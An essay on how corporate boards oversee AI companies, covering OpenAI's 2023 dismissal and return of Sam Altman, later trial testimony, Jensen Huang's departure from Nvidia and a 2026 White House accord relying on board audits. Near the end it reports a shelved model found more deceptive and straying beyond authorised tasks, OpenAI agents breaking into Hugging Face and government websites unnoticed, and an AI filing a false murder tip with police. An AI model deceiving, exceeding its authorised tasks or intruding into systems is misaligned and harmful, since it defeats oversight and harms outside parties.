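Enron's directors could have stopped the partnerships at any time, because nobody disputed their authority over Fastow. Questioning him would have meant an awkward conversation. OpenAI's directors faced a much harder problem when they acted against a founder whom most of the staff wanted to keep.

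### Four votes at OpenAI

In November 2023, six people sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. Three worked for the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

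The board began the year with nine members, but three left and nobody replaced them. Dismissing Altman would have taken five votes on a board of nine but took only four on a board of six. Since Altman and Brockman were unlikely to agree, all four of the other members had to vote for it.

Sutskever had spent about a year collecting evidence to show the directors what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026). McCauley testified in the same trial that the board was concerned about Altman's resistance to oversight, his honesty and complaints from senior staff, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

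On Friday, November 17, the four voted to dismiss Altman. He was in Las Vegas when Sutskever told him on a video call, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the magazine 中国企业家杂志 that draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as president. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

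The decision began to unravel at once. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly supported Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024), and supplied the computers that OpenAI depended on.

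Murati had complained to the directors about Altman's management, but she soon started working to bring him back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Jurors in 2026 saw a text exchange in which Altman asked her whether things were going well or badly, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune (2026)).

Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America recounts. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg interview. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, also signed.

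Four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two newcomers joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman returned to the board in March 2024.

### A majority that could not make its decision last

The directors who opposed Altman never lost their majority. After they removed Altman and Brockman, four people remained on the board, and when Sutskever changed sides, the other three could still have outvoted him. They gave way because nearly all the staff were threatening to quit, which would have left a new chief executive with almost no company to run.

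The staff had become a second body whose consent the decision required. Suppose OpenAI needed at least 400 of its 770 employees to keep operating. The smallest group of employees that could block the board's choice would then be

770 − 400 + 1 = 371.

The letter had almost twice that many signatures. The rules required four votes to dismiss Altman, but keeping him out also required the cooperation of several hundred people who had no vote.

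Microsoft's offer made the threat credible, because employees could leave together without giving up their pay, their colleagues or access to powerful computers. The crisis also put in doubt an upcoming sale of some of their shares to investors, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The letter therefore cannot show how many employees signed because they admired Altman, how many because they feared for their savings and how many because everyone around them had. Once most of the staff seemed ready to go, even someone who agreed with the board had little reason to stay.

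In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Elon Musk that a threat to quit would carry little weight once the company was on track to AGI. In 2023 a staff threat to quit decided who ran the company. Their prediction could still come true if AI replaces most of the staff. A board could then dismiss a chief executive without fearing a walkout, but a chief executive could also ignore a walkout.

Dismissing a leader is unusually hard for a board because it needs a successor, investors who will keep funding the company, and staff who will work for the new person for months. Halting a release mainly requires people not to act, and a handful of engineers can keep a model offline. OpenAI's crisis is strong evidence that a board may be unable to replace a popular founder, but weaker evidence that it could not have stopped the release of one model.

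But a board's power to order a halt depends partly on its power to dismiss the chief executive. A chief executive who knows the board cannot dismiss him has less reason to obey the order.

### Was the board wrong, or only unprepared?

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the cause was a breakdown of trust between Altman and the earlier board, not concerns about product safety or the company's finances. The firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

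The firm also criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable and for not warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Taylor, who by then chaired the board, told reporters that his predecessors had acted in good faith, according to Daily Journal.

WilmerHale's finding does not show that the dismissal was right or wrong, because a decision can be within a board's discretion without being necessary. The review is also limited support for either side because the firm worked for a board that had taken office as part of the deal to bring Altman back, and OpenAI published only a summary, which outsiders cannot check against the evidence.

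Testimony in 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made it harder to separate questions of trust from questions of safety. Murati said under oath that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that he had not been telling the truth (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*). If she is right, his honesty was a safety issue even if the model was harmless. Directors rarely test models themselves, so a chief executive who misinforms his colleagues about a safety review can disable the board's oversight without breaking any voting rule.

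Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Murati also accused Altman of telling different people opposite things. Altman denied the central charge, testifying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

The witnesses spoke under oath, but many had taken sides in 2023 and had reputations to protect. The verdict did not resolve their conflicting accounts, because the case was about OpenAI's change of purpose.

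There are three main ways to understand what happened:

- The directors were right about Altman, and investors and staff with money at stake defeated them.
- They may have been right about him, but they lost because they had prepared so badly.
- They were wrong, and the staff corrected their mistake.

Murati's view is closest to the second. She had serious complaints about Altman, but said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he had not come back. According to 凤凰网科技, Toner answered that Murati had been watching to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind. This is a good objection, because Murati was the board's own choice as interim chief executive. If she had publicly explained her complaints and asked people to stay, the staff might have reacted differently, though nobody can know how many would have listened.

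The evidence that the board prepared badly is stronger than the evidence about Altman's character, because it does not depend on whose account one believes. The directors asked 770 people to accept Altman's removal without telling them what he had done. They also appointed an interim chief executive without making sure she supported the decision.

They had a reason for secrecy, though. Sutskever later testified that he kept his evidence from Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions disappear if he knew about them. A board that warns staff and investors in advance also warns the chief executive, who can use the time to organise them against it.

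The board could have suspended Altman on full pay and appointed an outside investigator the same day. Staff would have been waiting for a report instead of reacting to a final decision, and the directors would have had time to line up a successor. Altman might still have rallied people against the suspension, but it is harder to justify threatening to resign over an unfinished inquiry.

The directors who might have tried again had left the board within a few weeks. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors did not seem to have the same kind of safety experience as those they replaced.

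### Nvidia's board and Jensen Huang

Three years later, a very different departure took place at Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. On November 12, 2026, the company announced that Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive for 33 years, had resigned with immediate effect and was also leaving the board. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over while the directors looked for a successor. 中国企业家杂志 notes that the announcement gave no reason.

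In their commentary *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era*, Whitehead and Nash (2026) write that the board had opened an investigation into Huang's personal relationships, one of which raised security concerns, and that he resigned soon afterwards. Because, on their account, he resigned rather than being dismissed, it remains unknown whether the directors would have voted him out and whether that decision would have lasted. Fortune reported within days that he was interested in coming back.

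Huang was in a weaker position than most founders of technology companies. Nvidia has one class of shares, and he held less than 4% of the votes. To replace the directors, he would have needed about 48% of the remaining votes. Musk, by contrast, can lose his posts at SpaceX only through a vote of the Class B shares. He personally holds about 91.6% of them, so his removal would require his own vote, as Whitehead and Nash observe.

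Altman had no such shares in 2023, and no shareholder could outvote OpenAI's non-profit board, so he was legally even easier to remove than Huang. A founder's votes show how hard he is to dismiss on paper, but the difficulty in practice also depends on who would leave with him. At Nvidia, an investigation preceded Huang's departure, and his interim successor was already running the company's finances. These differences fit the view that preparation matters, but two cases cannot prove it, and Huang's alleged conduct was nothing like Altman's.

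The Nvidia board also did not have to judge a technical risk. Directors can understand a personal scandal without help from the executive under investigation, but to decide whether a model is deceptive, they need evidence from people who usually work for that executive.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

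Jain explains why the model failed but not who made the decision. Under the release rules Stokel-Walker describes, it could have been Altman, someone he had designated, or the foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's standards, so management had grounds to stop its release without the committee using its power to do so. Management most likely made the decision, perhaps knowing that the committee could step in. This is an inference from the rules, and a record of who voted or signed would be much better evidence.

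The decision shows that a leading AI company will sometimes give up a planned release because of its own safety tests. But if management made the decision, the people in charge were restraining themselves. The committee's power would be tested only if Altman wanted to release a model and the committee refused. OpenAI could let outsiders see when this happens by publishing, for each model it releases or shelves, who made the decision, what the committee recommended and whether anyone was overruled.

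### Audits that go back to the board

The voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, relies heavily on company boards. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes a "morally binding" commitment that encourages companies to set up internal controls during training and a team to prevent unintended intrusions. Each company would also hire an outside auditor to report to an independent committee, which Mark Zuckerberg said is the company's own board of directors.

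No public authority receives the audits or can punish a company for ignoring them. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement, but did not say what they would be. President Trump suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, but did not settle who would serve on it or what powers it would have.

An audit can help a board that wants to act, because it gives directors evidence independent of the chief executive. OpenAI's board had no such evidence to show the staff in 2023. But Enron's directors did nothing when their outside auditor told them that the company's accounting was high-risk. The auditor also had a financial reason not to push them harder, since Enron paid it more in 2000 for consulting than for auditing.

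The arrangement is weakest where a founder controls the board's election. An auditor at Meta who found that Zuckerberg had taken an unacceptable risk would report it to directors Zuckerberg can replace. If the auditor also had to send the report to a regulator, the directors could not suppress it, and they could truthfully tell him that they had to respond.

Recent events give some reason to want a reader outside the company. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned managers that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during tests. The managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that the agents had also got into US government websites without OpenAI noticing.

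After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had submitted a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, the White House declared that companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). The government would then learn of incidents that a company had noticed, but a warning in an audit that a model might cause one would still go only to the board.
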